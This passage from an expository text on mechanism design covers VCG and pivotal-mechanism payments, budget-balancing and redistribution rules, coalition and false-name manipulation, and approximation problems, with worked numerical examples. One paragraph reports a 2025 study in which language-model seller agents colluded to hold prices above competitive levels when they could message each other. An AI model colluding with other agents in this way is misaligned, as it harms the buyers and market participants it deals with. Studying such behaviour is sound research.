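| Friend | Ideal number | Tax | Refund | Net payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Archie | 20 | 100 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Betty | 40 | 0 | 133.3 | −133.3 |
| Veronica | 60 | 100 | 33.3 | 66.7 |

Nobody's report affects their own refund, and no money leaves the group. The trick fails for a group of two. The colleagues whose favourite brightness levels were 75% and 100% would owe 78.1 each, but each person's refund could depend only on the other's favourite, so the refunds can't add up to the total paid in every case. Laffont and Maskin prove that two people can never have a balanced rule of this kind if each can always shift the chosen quantity slightly by changing their report. For three or more people, they show that balance is fragile, since replacing the squared term in the formula with a cubed one destroys it.

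Green and Laffont, Leonid Hurwicz and Mark Walker each found a different proof that Groves payments cannot balance in general. Walker's *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism for Making Optimal Public Decisions* (1980) also showed that, in the broad class of situations he studied, any strategy-proof mechanism fails to be Pareto efficient "virtually everywhere", not just for rare combinations of values.

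Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, extended this to ordinary trade between people who own different goods. Their theorem covers every continuous strategy-proof mechanism, unless the participants divide into groups with no potentially conflicting interests. That exception suggests a way to avoid losing the surplus. If a second office down the corridor also uses the pivotal mechanism, the two offices can swap their surpluses. Ana's report doesn't affect what the other office collects, so the swap doesn't change her incentives, and the two offices together lose no money. The swap requires a second group that doesn't care about the first group's lights, and it stops working if the two offices agree to inflate each other's payments.

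### Balancing by giving something else up

A group with no disinterested neighbour to take the leftover money can still balance its payments if it gives up either strategy-proofness or the guarantee of choosing the socially optimal outcome.

Boi Faltings proposed in 2004 to ignore some people's reports and give those people the money collected from the others. In the office, the organiser could pick one colleague at random, run the pivotal mechanism on the other two, and pay the proceeds to the colleague left out. That colleague cannot affect the decision or the proceeds, and the other two have the usual incentive to report truthfully.

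| Left out | Outcome | Money paid to that person | Group's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Bright | 0 | 14 |
| Ben | Dim | 4 | 11 |
| Cleo | Medium | 6 | 16 |

The average total is 13.67, which beats the pivotal mechanism's 12 even though the organiser picks the wrong setting two times out of three. It is still slightly worse than leaving the lights on Bright.

The better-known alternative keeps the social optimum and gives up strategy-proofness. It is the reporting mechanism from the Mannheim experiment, which Arrow, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet devised. Pratt and Zeckhauser, in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, call its transfers expected-externality payments. Let eᵢ(rᵢ) be the total value that the others can expect from the outcome when person i reports rᵢ, given the known odds of each value and assuming the others are honest. Person i then pays

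pᵢ = [sum of eⱼ(rⱼ) over everyone else] / (n − 1) − eᵢ(rᵢ)

Each person receives their own e, and the others pay for it in equal parts, so the payments always add up to zero. Person i's report does not affect what i pays towards the others' e. The amount i receives makes i care about the others' expected value as much as i's own value.

In the earlier example of two residents and a project that costs 1, suppose both know that each value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A resident who reports r gets the project built with probability r, and e(r) = (1 + r − r²)/2. A resident with true value θ therefore expects θr + (1 − r)/2 + e(r), minus an amount that doesn't depend on r. Leaving that amount out, this simplifies to θr + 1 − r²/2, which is largest at r = θ, so reporting honestly is best. If the values are 0.9 and 0.2, the first resident pays the second 0.58 − 0.545 = 0.035,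 the project goes ahead, and the two keep the full 1.1.

However, honesty is the best choice only on average. If the first resident knows that the other also values the project at 0.9, the project will go ahead as long as the first reports more than 0.1. The first resident's best report is then 0.5, which raises their e from 0.545 to 0.625. The same lie is also better than honesty if the first resident only believes that the other's value is at least 0.5. If that belief is wrong and the other's value is 0.3, the reports add up to 0.8 and the residents drop a project worth 1.2 to them.

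The organiser therefore needs to know what people believe about each other, and those beliefs must match the odds in the formula. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet show in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* that the budget can be balanced if people's beliefs meet a certain condition. Independent values, as in the example, meet it, and with more than two people almost all other patterns of belief also allow a balanced rule. A firm that has made the same decision hundreds of times could plausibly know the odds, but a village considering its only bridge is unlikely to. The rule can also leave some people worse off than under the default outcome, for the same reasons as other rules without outside money.

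### Surplus and influence in large groups

Green and Laffont proved that the expected tax per person under the pivotal mechanism tends to zero as a group grows. The group's total loss may not, because it depends on how close the decision is. For example, in a yes-or-no project, each person's value, net of their share of the cost, might be drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1 in an evenly split group, or from −0.8 to 1.2 in a group that leans in favour. The figures below use a normal approximation for the sum of these values.

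| Group | Chance that a given person is pivotal | Expected gain from deciding correctly | Expected total tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 people, evenly split | 3.5% | 2.30 | 1.15 |
| 10,000 people, evenly split | 0.35% | 23.0 | 11.5 |
| 100 people, leaning in favour | under 0.01% | 20.0 | 0.003 |

When opinion leans clearly one way, almost nobody is pivotal and the surplus is negligible. When opinion is evenly split, the average tax shrinks as the group grows, but the number of taxpayers grows faster than the average tax shrinks, so the total rises with the square root of the number of people. This total equals half of what the group gains by deciding correctly, whatever its size.

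In the evenly split case, rules that keep all the money in the group do better than the pivotal mechanism. With 100 people, the pivotal mechanism leaves the group with 1.15 after taxes, while a majority vote without payments yields 1.99, even though it sometimes picks the wrong option. Leaving out one random person's report and giving that person the taxes yields 2.29, because a single missing report rarely changes the decision. The vote does well here partly because people's values are spread evenly over a narrow range. It would do much worse if a small minority cared far more than everyone else.

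People also have less reason to report at all when they are unlikely to be pivotal. In the evenly split group of 10,000, if one unit is worth €100, a person gains about 12 cents on average by filling in the form. Tideman and Tullock likewise worried that few people in a large electorate would bother to study the question.

### Refunds that depend on the others

In 1997 Martin Bailey proposed giving each person 1/n of the surplus that the organiser would have collected in their absence. This refund gives no one a reason to misreport, because a person's report can't change their own refund. In the office example, Ben and Cleo would agree on Bright without Ana and pay nothing, so Ana's refund is zero. Without Ben, Ana would pay 4, which is Cleo's loss from having Dim instead of Bright, so Ben gets a third of that, 1.33. Without Cleo, Ana would pay 2 and Ben 4, so Cleo gets 2. The organiser returns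 3.33 of the 4 points, and the group ends up with 15.33, more than the 14 it would get from leaving the lights alone.

Bailey's rule is designed to balance only on average, so the refunds can exceed the surplus. If Cleo's values were 0, 6 and 0, Medium would win by a wide margin and nobody would pay anything, but the formula would still award refunds totaling 4 points.

Cavallo, in *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (2006), gives up some of the refund to rule out deficits. For each person, the organiser finds the smallest surplus that could have resulted if only that person's report had been different, and pays them 1/n of it. This smallest surplus can't be larger than the actual one, so the n refunds can't add up to more than the organiser has collected.

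The rule works well in auctions. Suppose the three colleagues jointly own the parking space, which is worth 9 points to Ana, 8 to Ben and 6 to Cleo. Ana gets it and pays 8. Each person's refund is a third of the smallest surplus that could arise from any bid they might make. That surplus is the second-highest bid among the other two, which is 6 for Ana and Ben and 8 for Cleo. The refunds are therefore 2, 2 and 2.67, so the organiser returns 6.67 of the 8 points. With n bidders, the unreturned amount is 2/n times the gap between the second- and third-highest bids, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. In Cavallo's four-person example, with bids of 10, 8, 5 and 4, the refunds amount to 81% of the payment.

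In the light example, the same rule returns nothing:

- If Ana had no preference, Ben and Cleo would both get Bright and nobody would pay.
- If Ben had Ana's tastes, Dim would win with or without any one of them, and nobody would pay.
- If Cleo's values were 0, 6 and 0, nobody would pay, as above.

The smallest possible surplus is therefore zero for each of them, so each refund is zero too. Cavallo proves that this always happens when people's values can be any numbers, because one person can always report values that leave no one with any influence. He also proves that, in this case, no other rule can return anything if it always chooses the optimal outcome, is strategy-proof, never runs a deficit and never leaves anyone with a negative payoff.

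This result doesn't apply to auctions because a bidder doesn't care who else gets the object, so no two bidders can agree about who should get it. Other limits on people's values can help too. Suppose everyone knows that Cleo can never value Medium at more than 3 points above Dim. Then Ben owes at least 1 point whenever Medium wins, and Cleo herself would owe more than that if another setting won, so she can safely get a refund of a third of a point. Cavallo ran simulations in which each person had one outcome of their own that the others cared less about. The share returned hardly changed until the others' possible values for that outcome were halved, then rose steadily as they were reduced further. It was also higher in larger groups.

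### Guarantees for a yes-or-no project

Refunds can return more of the leftover money if they may also be negative, so that a person sometimes pays more than under the pivotal mechanism in exchange for larger refunds in other cases. Researchers have studied this mostly for the decision whether to build a project of known cost. They measure a rule by its *worst-case efficiency ratio*, α, the smallest share of the best possible total utility that it achieves over all possible sets of values.

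Let the project cost 1, let each of n people value it at somewhere between 0 and 1, and let each keep 1/n if they don't build it. The best total is S = max(sum of values, 1). Every VCG mechanism that never runs a deficit and guarantees the share α satisfies

(n − 1)S ≤ h(θ₋₁) + … + h(θ₋ₙ) ≤ (n − α)S

for every list of values θ. The left side rules out a deficit. The right side limits the money lost to the group to (1 − α)S.

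*Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems* (Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues, 2012) starts from the pivotal mechanism, which guarantees only 1/n of the maximum total value. The worst case occurs when one person values the project at its full cost and the others don't want it. That person pays what the others would have kept without the project, which is (n − 1)/n of its cost. Cavallo's rule returns none of this payment, because any one person could have reduced the total payments to zero by reporting a different value.

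They then looked for a limit that no VCG mechanism could beat. For three people, the argument uses four cases, in which zero, one, two or three of them value the project at 1 and the rest value it at 0. H₀, H₁ and H₂ are a person's Groves term when zero, one or two of the others report a value of 1.

- With no supporters, avoiding a deficit requires 3H₀ ≥ 2, so H₀ is at least 2/3.
- With one supporter, the guarantee requires H₀ + 2H₁ ≤ 3 − α, so 2H₁ is at most 7/3 − α.
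- With two supporters, avoiding a deficit requires 2H₁ + H₂ ≥ 4, so H₂ is at least 5/3 + α.
- With three supporters, the guarantee requires 3H₂ ≤ 3(3 − α), so H₂ is at most 3 − α.

The last two conditions together give 5/3 + α ≤ 3 − α, so α can't exceed 2/3. Naroditskiy and colleagues found a rule that achieves exactly 2/3 for three people. Guo (2023), in *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, later found a simpler one. If the other two people report x and y, with x the smaller, the Groves term is

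h(x, y) = 2/3 + (2/3) × max(x + y − 1, 0) + (1/6) × max(5x + 3y − 2, 0)

Applying this formula to Dora, Emil and Fay's project, which cost 30, shows the benefit of the guarantee. The table gives the money lost to the group.

| Values of Dora, Emil, Fay | Best total | Lost, pivotal mechanism | Lost, Guo's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30, 0, 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 16, 9, 8 | 33 | 3 | 5.33 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 90 | 0 | 30 |

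The rule halves the loss in the pivotal mechanism's worst case, but it loses more in the original example, and it takes a third of the total from three people who all want the project badly. A rule with a high guarantee therefore isn't necessarily the better choice for a particular group. If the three expect to agree, the pivotal mechanism is better for them.

Naroditskiy and colleagues derived upper limits for every group size and conjectured that some rule attains each of them. The limits approach 1 as the group grows, though not steadily. Matching rules have been difficult to find. Guo's *An Asymptotically Optimal VCG Redistribution Mechanism for the Public Project Problem* (2019) builds a rule for n people out of the three-person case. The rule takes three people at a time and treats the other n − 3 as one block. If the block alone values the project at more than its cost, all three can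 tell that the project will go ahead whatever they report, and the Groves terms can be exactly right. Otherwise the rule uses an extension of a three-person formula. It averages over all possible groups of three. It guarantees (n + 1)/(2n), which is 2/3 for three people and falls towards 1/2 as n grows.

Guo's 2023 paper used a neural network as the Groves term. A solver searched for the values that violated the two inequalities most, and the network trained on them. Since the solver could handle only tiny networks, Guo trained larger ones and pruned them, hoping to find a small part that learned well. For four and five people, the resulting rules come within 0.0001 of the conjectured limits, which for practical purposes settles the conjecture for those sizes.

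| People | Pivotal mechanism | Guo's 2019 rule | Guo's neural networks | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.571 | 0.713 | 0.748 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.550 | 0.690 | 0.882 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.525 | 0.547 | 0.837 |

Testing such rules on random values is misleading because it can miss the worst cases. For ten people, one of Guo's networks guaranteed 0.685, but its worst result among 10,000 random cases was 0.765. In *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks*, Wang, Zuo and Guo (2021) trained a network only on random values, and it seemed to guarantee 0.896 for ten people. They then trained a second network to find bad cases, and it found some in which the first would have run a deficit of several times the best total.

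Wang and colleagues also trained rules to do well on average for a known distribution of values, and these came close to the theoretical best. Doing well on average may be the more useful aim for a group that knows its members' tastes fairly well. Similarly, the rule in Guo's 2019 paper loses nothing with a probability of at least 95.4% when 20 people's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and at least 99.1% with 50 people. But 20 such people together value the project at 10 on average and it costs 1, so the decision is almost never close.

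### Estimating the error of the estimate

The same 2019 paper includes a rule whose guarantee approaches 1 as the group grows, if everyone's value is a fraction of the cost with a denominator no larger than some constant C. Guo called this a minor assumption, since people state values in whole cents. But the proof relies on exceptional cases becoming rare, and their share shrinks only in proportion to C²/n. For a bridge that costs €1 million, C is 100 million, so the group would have to be much larger than 10¹⁶ people. Without the assumption, the rule can collect almost three times the best total, as it does when each of n people values the project at 1/n of the cost.

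Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, proved that a guarantee approaching 1 is possible for any values between 0 and 1, using a construction that an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found. Let s be the sum of all the reports and s₋ᵢ the sum without person i's. The *shortfall* g is max(1 − s, 0), the amount by which the reports fall short of the cost. The ideal Groves term would be

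hᵢ = s₋ᵢ + ((n − 1)/n) × g

These terms add up to (n − 1)S, so no money would be left over. But g depends on person i's own report, which the organiser must not use in i's Groves term, so the rule estimates g instead.

To estimate the shortfall, the organiser replaces the missing report with one drawn at random from the group's reports and averages over all the draws. Suppose a project costs €100, and half of the group's 100 residents value it at €2 and half at nothing. The total is exactly €100, so the true shortfall is zero. For a resident who reported €2, the others' total is €98. Half the draws bring it back to €100 and half leave it at €98, so the estimated shortfall is €1. For a resident who reported nothing, the others' total is already €100, so the estimate is zero. The average estimate is €0.50. This error enters the total payments 99 times, so the group loses €49.50.

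**Estimating the error.** Without using a resident's report, the organiser can't know how far off the estimate for that resident is, but can work out the error for every possible total. Here, the estimate is €0.50 too high if the total is exactly €100 and correct if it is any other even number. Because the error depends only on the total, the organiser can estimate it with the same random draws. This gives €0.25, and subtracting it lowers the estimated shortfall to €0.25.

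The error in the corrected estimate also depends only on the total, so the organiser can estimate that error too and repeat the procedure as often as needed.

| Rounds | Estimated shortfall (true value 0) | Money lost | Guo's limit on the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €0.50 | €49.50 | €99 |
| 2 | €0.25 | €24.75 | €66 |
| 3 | €0.19 | €18.56 | €54 |
| 9 | €0.10 | €9.72 | €35 |

The limit in the last column comes from the main step of the proof. After m rounds, the average error is at most 1/Hₘ times the average report, where Hₘ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. Hₘ grows without bound, but very slowly.

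To prove the limit, Guo writes the shortfall as a mixture of cosine waves of every frequency u. Swapping one randomly drawn report for another keeps the shape of each wave and multiplies its height by a factor q(u) between 0 and 1. Each round of correction therefore multiplies the remaining error at that frequency by 1 − q(u), and m rounds leave (1 − q(u))ᵐ. This is never more than −log q(u)/Hₘ. A theorem from complex analysis, the Poisson–Jensen inequality, then shows that

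(1/π) ∫ (−log q(u)/u²) du, integrated from 0 to ∞, is at most s/n

and s/n is the average report. Because the limit is proportional to the average report, many tiny values are no harder to handle than a few large ones. If everybody has the same value, the random draw replaces the missing report exactly and the estimate is perfect. This includes the case of n people at 1/n each, which defeated the 2019 rule.

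The calculation so far lets the organiser draw any of the n reports, but the actual rule leaves out the person's own report and draws only from the other n − 1. This changes each draw by about one part in n. The number of draws roughly doubles with each round of correction, however, so the extra error can reach 4m × 2ᵐ/n times the average report. Further rounds therefore help only up to a point, and larger groups can use more rounds before reaching it.

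**Preventing a deficit.** The remaining error may have either sign, so the organiser might pay out too much. Let b be the sum of the two limits:

b = 1/Hₘ + 4m × 2ᵐ/n

The organiser adds a surcharge of (b/n) × s₋ᵢ to each person's payment. The surcharge depends only on the others' reports, so it doesn't affect anyone's incentives, and together the surcharges cover the largest possible deficit. In the worst case, the estimated shortfall is too high and the group is already paying too much, so the surcharge doubles the loss. The rule therefore guarantees a share of at least 1 − 2b. Choosing m to be about half the base-2 logarithm of n makes the guarantee 1 − O(1/log log n), so the loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/log log n.

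A double logarithm grows so slowly that the guarantee is weak for any group of realistic size. These figures come from the formula, using the best number of rounds for each group size.

| People | Guaranteed share, 2026 rule | Guaranteed share, 2019 rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | none | 0.50 |
| 1 million | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.68 | 0.50 |

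A million people are guaranteed only about a quarter of the best total, and the 2026 rule's guarantee overtakes the older one's only at around 10¹⁴ people. Actual losses may be much smaller than these guarantees allow, as they were in the example with 100 residents before the surcharge. Guo doesn't know whether either of the two limits is tight. If the loss from leaving out a person's own report grew only polynomially with the number of rounds, the overall loss would shrink in proportion to 1/log n instead.

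The payments are also hard to compute. Guo calculates that working through every draw would take around 10¹⁰⁹ arithmetic operations for a million people and nine rounds. Sampling the draws at random is fast and keeps the rule strategy-proof, but the organiser then avoids a deficit only on average.

Nobody has found a rule that attains the conjectured limit for six or more people. None of these guarantees covers a choice between several options, such as three light settings, a case that Naroditskiy and colleagues left for future work.

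## Groups that coordinate their reports

Strategy-proofness protects a group against one person lying, but not against two people who change their reports together. Suppose Ben and Cleo agree to each add 20 points to their reported value for Bright.

| Person | Dim | Medium | Bright | Payment | Payoff after the lie | Payoff if all are honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
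| Ben | 0 | 6 | 28 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Cleo | 2 | 5 | 26 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 16 | 54 | 0 | 14 | 12 |

Bright wins easily. Without Ben's report, Cleo's 26 points are still enough for Bright to win, so Ben is not pivotal. The same is true of Cleo, so neither of them pays anything. The true value of the outcome falls from 16 to 14, and Ana bears the loss. The three colleagues together have more after payments, but only because the organiser no longer collects 4 points from them.

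Each point that Cleo adds to her report for Bright takes a point off Ben's price for it, until that price reaches zero, and Ben's exaggeration does the same for her. Ben's honest price was 5 and Cleo's was 3, so Cleo only had to add 5 points and Ben 3. The rest of their exaggeration was a safety margin. In a coalition of any size, a member pays nothing once the other members' reports are enough to make the outcome win without that member's. Green and Laffont (1979) point out that economists noticed this weakness early, citing Vickrey's and Groves's original papers among those that mention it.

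Some joint lies remove the payments without changing the decision. If all three colleagues add 20 points to Medium, it still wins, nobody is pivotal, and the payoffs are 5, 6 and 5. None of them is worse off than with honest reports. But they would first have to work out together that Medium is the best setting, and anyone who prefers another setting has a reason to exaggerate during that discussion too.

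A coalition can also form among people who each dislike a project only slightly. Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015) give an example in *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms*. Ten people consider a project that costs 4 per person. It is worth 10 to each of three people and 3 to each of the other seven, so its total value is 51 and its cost is 40. The pivotal mechanism approves it and charges everyone 4, which leaves each of the seven with a loss of 1. None of them can stop the project alone. If all seven report zero, the total drops to 30, the project fails and nobody pays. Five people reporting zero would also stop the project without paying anything. Four would stop it too, but each would owe a tax of 3, which is more than the loss of 1 they would have had by reporting truthfully.

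### What a coalition needs

The members need an outcome that they would all rather have for free than the result of honest reporting. This is a weak requirement. Even Ana and Ben, whose favourites are at opposite ends, could both exaggerate their value for Medium, which would save Ana 3 points and Ben 1. Ben would prefer the deal with Cleo, though, because it gives him 8 instead of 6.

They also need to know roughly what the others will report, because a person who exaggerates can be charged up to the amount they report. If Dim were worth 40 to Ana, Bright would still win, by 54 to 42, but Ben would owe 16 points and Cleo 12. The risk is greater when the other side also exaggerates. Dev, the colleague behind the glass partition, values the three settings at 8, 2 and 0. Suppose the organiser includes him, and he and Ana each add 20 to Dim while Ben and Cleo each add 20 to Bright. Dim wins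 by 59 to 54. Ana owes 24 and Dev owes 23, which leaves each of them with −15. If all four had been honest, Dim would also have won, and Ana and Dev would have been left with 5 and 3.

Finally, they need to trust each other. The table shows what Ben and Cleo get if one of them goes back on the agreement.

| | Cleo is honest | Cleo adds 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben is honest | Ben 5, Cleo 5 | Ben 8, Cleo 3 |
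| Ben adds 20 | Ben 3, Cleo 6 | Ben 8, Cleo 6 |

Ben never gains by exaggerating. If Cleo exaggerates, he gets 8 whether or not he does the same, and his lie only saves her 3 points. If she doesn't, his lie leaves him 2 points worse off. So if Cleo keeps the agreement, Ben neither gains nor loses by breaking it. This makes the agreement more stable than a price-fixing cartel, where each firm can profit by undercutting the rest, but in a single decision only goodwill holds it together. If the group decides on something every week, Cleo will see from her own bill whether Ben kept his word, and can stop exaggerating for him if he didn't.

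Coalitions in auctions usually also have to compensate members who hold back their bids. Ben could lower Ana's price for the parking space from 8 to 6 by not bidding, but he would get nothing for it unless she paid him. *Collusion through communication in auctions* reports that transfers between bidders came up in 148 of 438 antitrust cases over bid-rigging. Ben and Cleo both get the bright light, so they don't need to pay each other and leave no payments as evidence.

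### One person under several names

A person who can take part under two names can coordinate two reports without the risk that a partner will break the agreement. Suppose Ben hands in two forms, each giving Bright 6 points and the other settings nothing. The totals with Ana's and Cleo's honest reports are 11, 10 and 18, so Bright wins. If either of Ben's forms were removed, Bright would still have 12 and win, so he pays nothing and gets 8 instead of 5. Ben doesn't exaggerate Bright's value to him on either form, so an organiser looking for implausibly high numbers would see nothing wrong.

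An organiser who can check that each person hands in only one form avoids this problem. That is easy in an office and harder on a website. Whether a second name helps also depends on how the group shares costs. Dora, Emil and Fay's project cost 30, so if Dora added a second name, the cost would be split four ways. She could make sure that neither name was pivotal, but she would owe 7.50 for each, or 15 in total, compared with 13 for an honest report. If the organiser instead counts the government as a participant and assigns no shares, Dora could get the project for nothing by handing in two forms, each claiming a value of 30, and the government would pay the whole cost. A flat reward for taking part makes the problem worse, because people can collect it again for every name they invent.

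### What groups did in the laboratory

Feri, Gantner and colleagues (2012), in *The pivotal mechanism revisited*, tested whether groups manipulate the pivotal mechanism. Groups decided on various alternatives, some of which set two subgroups against each other. The conditions favoured collusion, because everyone knew everyone else's preferences and one subgroup had a simple joint lie in which all its members did the same thing. Members of a subgroup could talk to each other in one treatment but not in the other.

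Subgroups colluded when they could communicate but showed little sign of it otherwise. *The Pivotal Mechanism Revisited* (Gantner, Höchtl and Sausgruber, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, adds that subgroups without communication did not learn to collude from experience alone, while those that could communicate colluded more over time.

The table for Ben and Cleo suggests why silence was enough to prevent joint exaggeration. Exaggerating alone is costly, and someone who hasn't spoken to their ally can't count on the ally doing the same. Feri and colleagues explain their data with a model in which people make mistakes, expect others to make them, and have beliefs about whether people in the same position will err in the same direction. The result is reassuring for strangers who fill in forms at home, but much less so for three colleagues who can talk over lunch and may know each other's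 tastes in lighting about as well as the participants knew each other's preferences.

Communication seems to matter similarly for software. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), language models acting as sellers in a simulated market tried to coordinate more often when they could message each other, and on average kept their asking prices above the competitive level. But they made less total profit over the 30 rounds, so they didn't coordinate very skilfully.

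### Limits on reports and on who is asked

Capping reports does little to stop coordination in a small group. Suppose nobody may report more than 10 points for any setting. Ben and Cleo can each report 10 for Bright and zero for the others. Bright then wins with 20 points, against 9 for Dim and 5 for the third setting. Neither Ben nor Cleo pays anything, because either of their reports alone outweighs Ana's 9 points for Dim. A cap below 9 would also cut Ana's honest report.

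Caps on reports work better in large groups, which also need them more. If 10,000 people have values for a project that are evenly spread between −1 and 1, the sum of their values is typically within about 60 of zero. Without a cap, two people who each claim 1,000 can push the project through with practically no risk of paying. Limiting reports to between −1 and 1 doesn't restrict any honest report, and it means the two can move the total by at most 4. A coordinated group of several hundred could still change a close decision.

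Green and Laffont suggested reducing collusion by using the reports of only a sample of people. If the organiser draws 500 of 10,000 residents at random, any two allies will both be in the sample about once in 400 draws, and an ally who is drawn alone does best by reporting honestly. A faction of 2,000 would still have about 100 members in the sample, so sampling protects against small conspiracies but not against large groups such as political parties.

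An organiser who knows who the allies are can treat them as one person. Ana alone would choose Dim, so Ben and Cleo would jointly owe what Ana loses, which is 4 points for Medium and 9 for Bright. Medium is worth 11 to the pair and Bright 14, so they would keep 7 from Medium or 5 from Bright, and Medium would win again. But Ben and Cleo would not want to reveal their alliance, because honest reports as separate people leave them with 10. *Coalition-Proof Full Efficient Implementation* (Safronov, 2018) describes an auction rule by Jing Chen and Silvio Micali that gets bidders to declare their allies, since the bids of declared allies no longer raise the winner's price. With a shared outcome, allies instead have a reason to hide their alliance, because an ally's separate report lowers the price.

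In *Robust coalitional implementation*, Guo and Yannelis (2022) reach a related general conclusion. Very few decision rules can withstand every possible coalition regardless of what people believe about each other, but an organiser who knows which coalitions can form has more rules to choose from.

### Payments between pairs of people

Safronov's own mechanism works even if its designer doesn't know who the allies are. He illustrates it with a town that can build one free park, either near two neighbours, here called Ida and Jon, or near Kai, who lives elsewhere. Each of the three values a nearby park at 8 or 20, with equal odds, and a park in the other place at nothing. The social optimum is to build near Ida and Jon, unless both have the low value and Kai has the high one.

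Under the pivotal mechanism, Ida and Jon can each claim 20 when their true values are 8 each. They then get the park for certain instead of half the time, and neither pays, because neither is pivotal. Their expected total rises from 8 to 16. Safronov notes that this is an equilibrium, so no one can gain by changing their report alone. Neighbours can also gain by coordinating under the expected-externality payments of Arrow, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. If only one of the two neighbours exaggerates, their expected total rises from −1 to 5.5.

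In Safronov's mechanism, everybody reports at the same time, and the organiser then opens the reports one by one in a fixed order. After each report is opened, anyone else whose expected payoff rose pays the increase to the person who made the report, and anyone whose expected payoff fell receives the decrease from that person. The table shows what happens if all three report the low value.

| Report opened | Expected payoffs: Ida, Kai, Jon | Payments |
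| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 13, 2.5, 13 | |
| Ida: low | 6, 5, 12 | Kai pays Ida 2.5, Ida pays Jon 1 |
| Kai: low | 8, 0, 14 | Ida and Jon each pay Kai 2 |
| Jon: low | 8, 0, 8 | None |

Kai pays or receives the exact change that other people's reports make to his expected payoff. If he is honest, he therefore gets 2.5 on average over his possible values, whatever Ida and Jon do. The payments add up to zero, so Ida and Jon together get the group's total minus Kai's 2.5, and they want that total to be as large as possible. If both have the low value, honesty gives them an expected 18 − 2.5 = 15.5, and the lie gives them 16 − 2.5 = 13.5. The same reasoning covers any coalition whose outsiders are honest. It also means that every equilibrium of the mechanism reaches the social optimum.

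The payments needn't be in cash. The Nottingham School of Economics suggests in its summary of the paper that a mayor could shift investment between districts instead.

With this protection, whether honesty is the best strategy now depends on what the others report. Safronov gives an example that fits two colleagues choosing a brightness level. Each person's favourite is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, and their loss grows with the square of the distance between their favourite and the chosen level. Someone who wants 50% and doesn't know the other's report should say 50%. If they learn that the other person has reported 80%, they should say 20%, because this reduces what they owe. Keeping reports sealed therefore matters more here than in the pivotal mechanism.

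Safronov also assumes that values are private and independent, that everyone knows the probability of each value, and that nobody can leave after learning their own value. The need to know the probabilities is hard to avoid because, according to a 1996 result by Jacques Crémer that he cites, no mechanism can in general make honesty a coalition's best strategy whatever the others report. The mechanism takes the list of participants as given, so it protects against collusion among real participants but not against invented ones.

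The effect of coalitions is less clear when values are correlated. Bierbrauer and Hellwig say that coalitions are then hardly an obstacle, because the organiser can use people's differing beliefs about each other to design bets that make them report truthfully, though weak correlations would require enormous bets. Safronov doubts that such bets would work against a large coalition, because it has more possible combinations of values than the people outside it. He assumes that coalition members share all their information and can pay each other, while Bierbrauer and Hellwig assume that members can't pay each other and must have reasons to be honest among themselves.

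### Why full protection leads back to voting

Bierbrauer and Hellwig study rules that resist both individual lies and coalitions when the organiser doesn't know what people believe about each other. For a yes-or-no project, any such rule that treats everyone alike is a vote, in which the decision can depend only on how many people are in favour and the payments only on whether the project goes ahead. With several possible amounts of a public good, the rules can be more complicated, but they still depend on counts of people and not on how much each person cares. Hagen (2023) finds a similar loss in procurement, where mechanisms that resist collusion among sellers are inefficient and may result in no purchase.

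The theorem already assumes weak coalitions, which can't use side payments and must themselves withstand breakaway groups, so its result is hard to avoid by assuming that coalitions are weak. An organiser can avoid it by accepting some risk of collusion, or by relying on known probabilities, as Safronov does.

In the office example, a majority vote would choose Bright, the same outcome Ben and Cleo got by lying, so the pivotal mechanism does no worse than a vote there even when they collude. In the ten-person example, a majority vote would reject a project worth 51 that costs 40, as the coalition of seven did. Bierbrauer and Hellwig point out that the threshold needn't be half. If the organiser knows in advance that supporters of such projects tend to care much more than opponents, requiring approval from three people in ten would be a better rule, and the project in this example would be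 built.

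## Large outcome sets and software that decides for many users

To run the pivotal mechanism, an organiser must find the largest total value for the whole group and, for each person, the largest total the others could reach without them. With three light settings, this can be done by hand. But suppose a town can afford 10 of 50 proposed facilities, such as pools, libraries and playgrounds. Each set of ten is a separate outcome, which makes 10,272,278,170 outcomes. A computer checking a million sets a second would take almost three hours. Choosing 20 out of 100 would take it about 17 million years.

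The task is easy if the values of the facilities add up, because the organiser can total the reports for each facility and pick the ten with the highest totals. But a family that lives near one pool gets little from another, so the organiser has to compare whole sets. If the organiser instead uses a quick procedure that finds a good set, though perhaps not the best one, and combines it with the VCG payments, honest reports may no longer be people's best strategy.

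### How an approximation rewards lying

Suppose the town can build two of three playgrounds. Dora's family lives in the north and Emil's in the south. Each family would use only its favourite of the two built, so it values a pair as much as its favourite playground in that pair.

| Resident | North | Centre | South |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dora | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Emil | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 6 |

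The best pair is North and South, with a total value of 12. The organiser uses a *greedy* procedure, which first picks the playground with the largest total and then the one that adds the most to it, settling ties alphabetically. It starts with Centre. North would then add 2 for Dora and South 2 for Emil, so it picks North. Centre and North together are worth only 10.

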